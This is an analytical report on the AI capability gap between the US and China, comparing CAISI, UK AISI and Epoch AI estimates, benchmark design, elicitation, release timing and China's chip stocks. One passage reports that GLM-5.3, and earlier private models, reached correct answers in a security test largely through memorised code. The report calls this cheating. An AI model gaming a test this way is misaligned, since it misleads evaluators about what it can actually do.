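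The models' release dates allow a rough conversion from points to months, which CAISI's evaluation doesn't provide. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. If GPT-5's score was about 800 points, like V4's, the American frontier rose by 460 points in eight and a half months, or about 54 a month. At that rate, CAISI's error margin for V4, 28 points in either direction, equals about half a month.

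The margin covers statistical noise in V4's score but not any error in the American line. Progress was also less smooth than a line implies. GPT-5.5 scored 261 points more than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released eleven weeks earlier. Still, eight months would be a fairly precise estimate if noise were the only problem.

The line's starting point matters more. In its July report, CAISI started from o1, the OpenAI model that it treats as the start of the era of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. There is a good case for starting there. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also combines many benchmarks into one scale, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. A line through the whole period would be too flat and would turn the same gap in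 points into more months. A gap of 8 index points equals about seven months at the faster rate and sixteen at the slower one.

Epoch AI estimates how far open models trail private ones without fitting a line. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It applied that label if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of simulated reruns of the data. The average lag was four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points in both cases, so changing the rule for a tie added two months to the lag, four times V4's error margin on CAISI's scale.

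*How far behind are open models?* measures the lag without a common scale. For each benchmark, the authors count the time between a private model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them 4.3 months later, in January 2025. The method is easy to check by hand, but it requires a judgement about whether some untested model would have passed the score sooner. The authors mostly left that judgement to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and overruled it in some cases.

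All of these methods measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, not how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated both for Kimi K3, a Chinese model announced in July 2026. Kimi K3 was about five months behind on Epoch's index, but the trend implied that Chinese models would take about eleven months to match Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model from April. An official judging how long an American advantage will last needs the second figure, which is less certain because it is a forecast.

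The choice of tests can change the lag more than any of this. CAISI calculated that V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, which would put it two months behind. On CAISI's own test suite, the same model was eight months behind.

DeepSeek's own claim was less flattering than CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's data. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), places V4 Pro above GPT-5.2 and slightly below GPT-5.4 on standard reasoning benchmarks, and concludes that it trails the frontier by about three to six months. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the gap feels larger. Kimi K3's estimated lag also depends on the index used. scaling01 calculated that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives more than half its weight to agent and coding tasks, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index.

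### Contaminated and held-out tests

CAISI defends its choice of tests mainly by citing contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Public benchmarks circulate on the internet, and developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, so test questions can end up in the training data without any cheating by the developer. A developer may also train a model heavily on tasks that resemble a popular benchmark without copying its questions, which raises the score but is not contamination in the strict sense. In both cases, the benchmark score overstates how well the model would do on unfamiliar work.

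The usual remedy is a held-out test, and the evidence suggests that it makes a difference. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were about four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The results were similar for Chinese open models alone. CAISI's estimate of eight months is consistent with the private figure, but the two are not entirely independent because both use ARC-AGI-2.

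V4 was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 34 points behind on PortBench, which isn't. The larger gap on PortBench seems to fit contamination, but PortBench may also be a harder test, on which smaller or weaker models fall further behind wherever they come from. GPT-5.4 mini, a private American model, had almost the same scores as V4 on both tests, 73 and 41 percent. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

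Because PortBench is a private benchmark, nobody outside CAISI can check its tasks for errors or see whether they happen to suit the way American models write code. Publishing the tasks would solve this problem but ruin the test. CAISI has promised a detailed description, which would help, and an outside auditor could examine the tasks without releasing them.

ARC-AGI-2 is easier to check because the ARC Prize Foundation, which created it, tests models itself. CAISI scores the puzzles differently, so its numbers differ from the official ones. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* gives the official scores as 85 percent for GPT-5.5 and about 69 for Opus 4.6, compared with CAISI's 79 and 63. Both American models scored about six points lower under CAISI's method, so there is no sign that it favoured them over V4.

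A more serious problem is that the puzzles may not have stayed secret. CAISI describes them as "held-out and uncontaminated", but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, acknowledges that they have been exposed to commercial services, with some risk of a leak. The risk applies mainly to American models, because testing GPT-5.5 means sending the puzzles to a service that runs it, whereas CAISI ran V4 on servers it controlled. If American developers had kept the puzzles and trained on them, their models' scores would have risen and V4's lag would look too long. There is no evidence that they did.

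DeepSeek's models have since improved quickly on the same puzzles. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) reports that an updated version of DeepSeek's smaller V4 model scored 61.4 percent at the end of July, compared with the 46 percent CAISI had measured for the larger V4 model in April. By 17 October another DeepSeek model had reached 78.1 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. That was still below GPT-5.5's official score from nearly six months earlier, so the lag on this benchmark was at least that long.

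A tester can also bias a comparison by running many benchmarks and reporting only those that give the desired answer. CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results, but the public can't verify this because the evaluation doesn't point to a dated list. The suite had also changed since NIST evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model from November 2025. NIST's table for that model included neither PortBench nor CTF-Archive-Diamond, two of the three benchmarks that account for most of V4's gap.

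Adding harder tests was reasonable because the best models were already scoring above 90 percent on some of the old ones. Committing to the tests in advance also rules out the worst kind of selection, choosing them after seeing V4's scores, but the suite could still favor skills American companies were already known to be good at. CAISI could remove most of the doubt by publishing a list of benchmarks and their weights before the next large Chinese release.

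### Tools, prompts and prices

Elicitation is the combination of prompts, tools and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Brand and Lambert think CAISI's was too basic. Developers train coding models to work inside elaborate programs such as Claude Code, but CAISI's agent did little more than let the model run commands in a loop until its tokens ran out. Brand and Lambert contrast the low scores on porting benchmarks with a real project in which the developers of Bun, a programming tool, ported it to a new language with a million lines of changes.

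Fixing the tools and token budgets, as CAISI did, is a reasonable way to keep the comparison fair, but it doesn't guarantee that every model gets equally close to its best. CAISI reported that mathematics scores in the July tests were 5 to 10 percent lower without a short instruction, supplied by the Chinese developer Z.ai, about how to lay out answers.

It is hard to tell which country a better test set-up would help. Brand believes open models are closer to private ones in real use than most people think, while his co-author Lambert believes the private models are further ahead. Giving each model the same number of tokens isn't neutral either, because if one model's tokens are much cheaper, a user with a fixed amount of money can let it work for longer or try again after a failure.

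CAISI compared V4's cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because it excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks. Counting only tasks that both models solved, it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

One American model is a weak basis for comparing two countries' industries. CAISI also chose it using public benchmarks, after arguing that V4 looks better on other people's benchmarks than on CAISI's. But the two models had similar overall scores, and the filter picked the American model best placed to compete with V4 on price. V4 still won on most of the tests, which makes the result more convincing. The result doesn't show what either country pays to run its models, because developers can set prices below cost to win customers.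 It also doesn't show how much someone would have to spend on V4 to match GPT-5.5 on a hard task, if that's possible at all.

### A government grading its rival

The Commerce Department's export controls give it a stake in CAISI's results. A long lag suggests that the controls are working, and a short one can support a case for tightening them, so it's unclear which the department would prefer. But as a US agency, CAISI has an interest in how the country's main competitor looks, and it chose the tests, ran them and wrote the summary.

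Some of CAISI's presentation favours the American side. Its chart comparing DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks with its own shows the benchmarks from CAISI's suite on which V4 lags, while the near-ties in mathematics appear only in the full table. The eight-month estimate uses all nine benchmarks, so this affects the reader's impression but not the calculation.

Several things make CAISI's evaluation more credible. It published the scores that favour V4, including the cost results. V4 is an open-weight model, so anyone with enough chips can rerun the public benchmarks. Researchers outside the government have also reached similar estimates using other methods. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The most doubtful parts of the evaluation are therefore the two held-out tests and the partly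 estimated cyber score, which outsiders are least able to check and which produce most of the lag.

### Five domains in one number

Item response theory can always produce a single ability score, even for a model that is excellent at some things and poor at others. Comparing the score's predictions with actual results is one way to test whether it is a good summary. If GPT-5.5 solves 96 percent of a set of equally difficult problems, a model 460 points weaker should solve about 63 percent. On PUMaC, a mathematics contest, GPT-5.5 and V4 both scored 96 percent. Real problems vary in difficulty, which would narrow the predicted difference, but only a very unusual mix of difficulties would remove it.

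A comparison of V4 with Opus 4.6, which was eleven weeks older, shows that the lag varies by domain. V4 did better on all three mathematics contests and about as well in science, so in those domains it was less than three months behind the American frontier, or at least behind a very good American model. It was 14 points behind Opus on the hacking challenges, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. The eight-month figure is an average of short lags in some domains and considerably longer ones in others, so it may not match the lag in any one domain.

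Even the parity in mathematics is doubtful. The three contests are for high-school students, and scores close to 100 percent can't show which model is better. As scaling01 noted, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on the much harder FrontierMath benchmark. CAISI's mathematics domain may therefore have made the overall lag look shorter than it was, just as the cyber estimate may have made it look longer.

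Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single "distance" because this hides which capabilities the models have. Under CAISI's own draft guidance, as described by ExecutiveGov, evaluators should specify the capability they are measuring and the intended use of the results. The V4 evaluation specifies the capability only vaguely, as "aggregate capability", and doesn't name a decision that the eight-month figure should inform.

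A single figure is still useful for following a trend if the tests and weights stay much the same, but it is a poor guide to decisions about a particular danger. An official worried about Chinese cyberattacks has little use for V4's scores in contest mathematics, and one judging China's scientific prospects may not care about hacking challenges. In July, CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber skills when it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It compared the model with an American release from four months earlier on that scale, and with one from six months earlier overall.

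## Successive estimates of the US–China gap and why they differ

Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISI published at least six evaluations of Chinese models, including one jointly with UK AISI and one that found an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Over roughly the same period, other researchers estimated that the best Chinese or open-weight models were about one to ten months behind, or 2.7 to 15 percent behind. A few of these figures contradict each other, but most measure different things.

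### The government evaluations

The series began at the end of September 2025, when CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The performance gap was much larger when models had to carry out tasks than when they only had to answer questions. In scores CAISI published that December, DeepSeek V3.1 got 89 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 90. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, V3.1 got 40 percent and GPT-5 got 74.

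The December evaluation mainly covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. CAISI considered it the most capable Chinese model when it was released. It solved 56 percent of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 67 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4, which was more than five months older. CAISI didn't use the scores to estimate a lag in months, but the lag on that benchmark must have been more than five months. Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than GPT-5 in one mathematics contest.

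CAISI called the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in mathematics and cyber (hacking skills). Both models scored 40 percent on the hacking benchmark Cybench, which fits that assessment. The rise from 37 to 51 percent on CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark, fits it less well.

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished testing the model on 8 July and published the results on 17 July. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyber, CAISI found it similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months.

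Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and a week later British and American testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used only two tests. ExploitBench is a public benchmark of 41 tasks about known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It gives partial credit for progress towards a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Kimi K3 scored 32 percent but produced no full exploits, while the strongest models produced 20 on average. The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. GLM-5.2 had stopped at step 11.

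Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than a month after Kimi K3. CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). CAISI gave it about 9.8 of 16 points on ExploitBench (61 percent), almost twice Kimi K3's score.

### Estimates from other testers

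UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on several simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like the best private models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro like one from five months earlier. In the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had found in internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. It chose the 70 tasks so that it could compare results over time, which makes the narrowing more credible than if the tests had changed.

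The study compares open models with private ones, though, not China with the United States. Both of its open models were Chinese, but a Chinese company's best model would not affect the result if the company kept it private. The broader range of four to eight months in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on outside data, has the same limitation.

Epoch AI has a separate index for cyber skills. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores private models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. The gap can look much smaller on general ability. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.3 a score of 60 on its Intelligence Index in August, the same as Kimi K3. An earlier calculation by scaling01 put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index. GLM-5.3 got the same score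 about a month later, so its lag would be a little over two months.

Other estimates are percentages. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found a difference of about 2.7 percent on a public leaderboard. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent. Seven weeks later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

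| Published | Source | Chinese or open model | Basis of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek models | Performance, cost, security, adoption | Behind on all four |
| Dec 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Eight benchmarks | Behind older US models on agent tasks |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks | 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall; cyber | 6 months; 4 months |
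| July 2026 | AISI (UK) | GLM-5.2, V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Cyber | Step 17 of 32, against 28.5 |
| July 2026 | *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* | Chinese models | Performance in June | 6 percent |
| Sept 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | Best open-weight model |
| Autumn 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| 2026 | Stanford AI Index | Best Chinese model | Public leaderboard | 2.7 percent |

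### Percentages, points and months

A gap of 3 percent and a lag of nine months can both be correct, because the size of a percentage gap depends heavily on how difficult the tests are. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 1 percent lower than GPT-5.5 on the PUMaC mathematics contest (95.5 against 96.4) and 47 percent lower on PortBench (41.7 against 78.0). An average made up mostly of contests on which both models score near the maximum would show almost no gap.

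Percentages of a leaderboard rating are even harder to interpret. On the best-known public leaderboards, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A formula then turns the votes into ratings on the same kind of Elo scale as CAISI's. Suppose the leading model has a rating of 1,500 and its rival is 2.7 percent lower, at about 1,460. A 40-point lead means that people would prefer the leader about 56 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing people's preferences. The votes also show which answers people like, usually after reading them quickly, so they are weak evidence about whether a model can complete a day's programming or break into a network.

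Measuring the gap in months avoids that problem but hides sudden jumps. In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, scored 57 percent. But GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in cyber, because it had matched the leading model from February. An American breakthrough widens the gap in points at once, while the lag in months grows only as time passes without a Chinese model that matches it. By the day before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the lag had grown to more than five months because the best Chinese model was still at the level of the leading model from February.

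### Which skills, and how many tests

UK AISI's range of 4 to 7 months comes largely from the difference between short tasks and long ones. The institute gives less weight to the long attacks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stops partway lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long job. Losing track would also matter in programming and research, so the longer lag may reveal more about general ability than one would expect from a cyber test.

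Estimates of China's lag in cyber are sometimes shorter and sometimes longer than estimates of its overall lag. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber than overall. For GLM-5.3, Epoch AI's estimate of the cyber lag is two or three times the lag implied by Artificial Analysis' general index.

An estimate based on only one benchmark is especially fragile. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws (84.5 against 83.8), but far lower on ExploitBench (54.4 against 78.0). A reader who saw only one of these results could conclude that China had caught up or that it was nowhere close, depending on which one. UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench alone to place Kimi K3 on their cyber scale, and warned that this made the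 margin of error larger for Kimi K3 than for other models.

A change in the tests can also look like a change in the gap. CAISI's estimate of the overall lag fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, which came out less than two months later. But the July scale left out the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which had accounted for about a third of V4's deficit against GPT-5.5. On the eight benchmarks used for both models, with each field weighted equally, GLM-5.2's average was only about two points higher than V4's, and nearly all of that came from the hacking challenges. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with an American model four months newer than the one it matched with V4. Two points is very little for four months of American progress, so the change of tests probably explains a good part of the apparent narrowing. UK AISI's narrower gap is better evidence of narrowing, although it covers only cyber.

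### Settings and token limits

Japan's AI Safety Institute showed in October 2026 that poor elicitation can make a model look much weaker than it is. Its researchers ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and got 0.61 points out of 16, well below the 2.80 they had measured for the older GLM-5.2. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), a Japanese news report, the model had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so it got no credit for them even if it had written working code. The researchers then changed three settings for how the test program handled the model's reasoning, including whether it sent earlier reasoning back to the model. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. The institute couldn't say how much each change had contributed.

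The researchers caught this problem because the first result was so strange, given that other testers had reported that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at hacking. A faulty setting that lowered a model's score by a fifth would be much harder to notice, and the tester might report a longer lag as a result.

| ExploitBench score | CAISI | UK AISI and CAISI | Japan's institute | Z.ai's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
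| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 24% | 18%, then 21% | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32% | – | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 38% | – | 33% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | – | – | – |
| Mythos Preview | 57% | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | about 61% | – | 4%, then 52% | 54% |
| Mythos 5 | – | – | – | 78% |

The remaining differences for GLM-5.3 have at least one ordinary explanation. CAISI let the model try each task three times and kept the best result, while the Japanese institute gave it one try. Extra attempts help a model that succeeds occasionally. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten runs, and the two best private models completed it in six and seven. If the true chance of success is 10 percent per run, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 65 percent. The gap would look much smaller if models were compared on their chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs.

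Cost therefore matters too. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run in the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For $85, an attacker could run V4 Pro about seventy times, but repeated runs would not help if the model always failed at the same step.

A larger test budget can widen the measured gap between models or leave it unchanged. In Z.ai's results from a timed test of attack development, reported by Baptista and Chen for Reuters, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The gap widened because the stronger model made better use of the extra time. UK AISI, however, found the same matches between open and private models when it raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 50 million per task and used a larger set of tasks. A small budget may hide much of the gap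 when models are far apart in strength, but little of it when they are similar.

CAISI also tests American models in a form the public can't use. When it tested GLM-5.2's capabilities, it had the outer safeguards on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 switched off so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. This is sensible for comparing what the two countries' developers can build. It is less suitable for judging what an ordinary criminal could do with each country's models, because a criminal can download GLM-5.2 but can't easily get the American models without those safeguards.

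UK AISI thinks its tests slightly understate the capabilities of open-weight models, because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. Its estimate of 4 to 7 months may therefore be a little too high.

Memorised material can also inflate test scores. The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that Irregular had planted in public software. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had seen private models do the same, so the inflation affects both sides and does not clearly favour either country.

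### Which estimates conflict

The estimates of GLM-5.3's cyber lag are more compatible than they look. Anthropic's tests put the model near Mythos Preview (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*), which was four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.3 had not quite matched it, the lag was at least four months, which fits Barry's estimate of 6 to 7 months. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of its 13 simulated attacks, and that private models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2, eight months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and used its own model as the yardstick, but the other two estimates do not depend on that comparison.

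Epoch AI's and Artificial Analysis' indexes are both meant to summarise a model's overall ability, but they give different estimates of the gap. By scaling01's calculations, Epoch AI's index put Kimi K3 three to four months further behind than Artificial Analysis' did. An official who relied on the shorter lag would expect an American advantage to disappear in weeks.

CAISI and Z.ai also disagree about GLM-5.2's programming ability. Z.ai placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 87 for Opus 4.8 and 79 for the older Opus 4.6, which CAISI tested in May. CAISI acknowledges that it tends to report lower scores on this benchmark than other testers do, but it ran the American models under the same limits. It also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, its private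 benchmark. CAISI's evidence on programming is stronger than Z.ai's, though outsiders can check only the SWE-Bench Verified results.

CAISI's two scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench also differ, with 21.4 percent in its own report and 24 percent in the joint one. Neither document explains why. The difference is small compared with the gap to Mythos Preview, but larger than the 0.9-point error CAISI reported for its score.

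### Release dates and unreleased models

All the lags above are based on the date when a company announced or released a model, which can be ambiguous. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for security checks. The announcement date is the better one for judging Z.ai's ability, while the later date, which adds half a month to the lag, is better for judging when attackers could run the model on their own machines.

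The date when a developer first had the capability matters more for a net assessment, and companies rarely publish it. A model may exist for months before anyone outside the company can use it. The effect on a capability lag is simple to write down:

true lag = published lag + American holding time − Chinese holding time

Holding time is the time between a developer reaching a level of capability in private and releasing a model at that level. The published lag for GLM-5.2 is six months. If, hypothetically, OpenAI had held its model for four months and Z.ai for one, the true lag would be nine months. If the holding times were reversed, it would be three. If they were equal, the published lag would be correct, however long they were. An analyst therefore needs to know only the difference between the two countries' holding times.

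The public evidence on that difference is thin. American companies have restricted some of their strongest models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend software, and later made Mythos 5 available only to vetted ones. Z.ai had a strong reason to release quickly rather than keep its best model private. KrASIA reported that by late June Z.ai's shares had risen more than 2,000 percent from their January listing as GLM-5.2 attracted attention. These examples make it somewhat more likely that the true lag between leading companies is longer than the published one.

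CAISI could test Mythos Preview, so it included the model in its comparison with GLM-5.2 even though the public couldn't use it. CAISI had no equivalent access to Chinese models. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and chose not to use Z.ai's own service. Comparing restricted American models with only public Chinese ones tends to make the American lead look too long.

Leaving out Mythos Preview can even reverse the order. In CAISI's July results, the best generally available American model on ExploitBench was GPT-5.5, at 41 percent. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 later scored 52 percent in the Japanese test, with one attempt per task. Compared with the July results, that score puts GLM-5.3 ahead if Mythos Preview is excluded, but the American side leads by at least four months if it is included. Newer American models that were not in the July results had appeared in the meantime, so GLM-5.3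 may never have led the American models on the market.

Chinese developers have also started to withhold capabilities and information. Z.ai initially limited GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users. It also made another model available anonymously under the name Ox Alpha. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai confirmed the model was GLM-5.3 Flash only after it had become popular. Until then, analysts who counted only models with a known developer would have omitted a Chinese model that people around the world were using.

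GLM-5.3 also suggests how quickly an unseen gap could change. Z.ai's description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the further training a model receives after its long initial training on text. The two share a base model, yet GLM-5.3 scored about two and a half times as high on ExploitBench in the Japanese tests. A developer can therefore greatly improve an existing model in private without repeating the initial training, the stage outsiders are most likely to notice because it occupies so many chips for so long. Because GLM-5.2's weights are public, a Chinese or American military laboratory could attempt the same thing without Z.ai's help, and no published benchmark would include the result.

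CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 lists only its own tests and Z.ai's published results as sources. If a classified estimate exists that also used private information from both countries, it could differ from the public figure by several months in either direction. An estimate that added private information about only one country's models could easily be less accurate than the public one, because it would correct for how long that country's developers hold models before release but not for how long the other's do.

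## Comparing chips, talent and military use

An exact figure for China's lag would be only part of a net assessment. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times the chips, it can run 100,000 copies to write software or look for security flaws while the other can run only 10,000. Analysts also have to weigh chips, talent, military use and dependence on the other side's models, most of which are harder to measure than test scores.

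### Counting chips

Compute is easier to count than talent or military use because chips are physical objects. Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. They divide a chip's peak number of calculations per second by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. For example, Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Each has about 15 percent of an H100's speed, so together they count as about 224,000 H100-equivalents. This understates the H20's value, because its fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at running finished models.

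In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zakaria added up the chips that China bought legally, smuggled in, made at home and rented in data centres abroad.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
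| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total range runs roughly from the sum of the four low estimates to the sum of the four high ones. The true total would reach either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation narrows the range to about 2.2 to 4 million. The errors may even partly cancel, since a company that can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has less reason to smuggle them.

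Corvino, in a companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, instead estimated how much compute China's AI industry needs, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors didn't compare numbers until they had finished, though Corvino concedes that both could be wrong in ways that happen to match. A comment under Zakaria's article cites a Chinese official's speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). That would be about 800,000 H100-equivalents if the official was counting 8-bit calculations, or twice as many if he was counting more precise 16-bit ones, so the figure doesn't settle much.

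The estimate of smuggled chips has the widest range relative to its size. Juniewicz (2026) estimated the number in two ways in *Diversion and resale*, a report for Epoch AI. She first added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as leaving legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases brought the total to about 530,000. She then estimated sales inside China from the number of black-market vendors and how much each one sold, which gave about 700,000. Her combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

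Much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Suppose investigators have found 200,000 smuggled chips. If they catch 80 percent of the trade, the true total is 250,000, but if they catch 10 percent, it is 2 million. Juniewicz considered both rates possible. A single new case can also change the estimate. Zakaria's central estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Customs records offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

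China's share of the world's AI compute depends on which of these chips an analyst includes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* put it at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, counting only chips that Chinese companies owned and leaving out smuggled ones. Zakaria's first three categories come to about 9 percent of his world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, or 14 percent with rented chips included.

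Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the total, or roughly 14 million H100-equivalents. But they rent out much of what they own. The largest uncertainty in Zakaria's rental estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. An analyst who compares the chips American companies own with the chips Chinese companies use will count that cluster for both countries.

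Rented chips are also less useful in a crisis, because Washington could order American companies to cut off their Chinese customers. Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. One of his readers replied that distance shouldn't prevent training and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle. If the reader is right, a large part of China's compute is more useful than Zakaria thought, as long as it remains available.

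### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimated that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, could produce 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026. It worked out how many chips each source of memory could support, because the scarcest component is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The total consists of 750,000 chips of a version that does without high-bandwidth memory, 430,000 of the older 910C using stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, 240,000 of a newer version using Chinese memory and 80,000 using smuggled memory.

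A 910C is worth about 0.77 of an H100, and the new Ascend 950, in either version, about half of one. The total is therefore roughly

(1,070,000 × 0.5) + (430,000 × 0.77) = 866,000 H100-equivalents.

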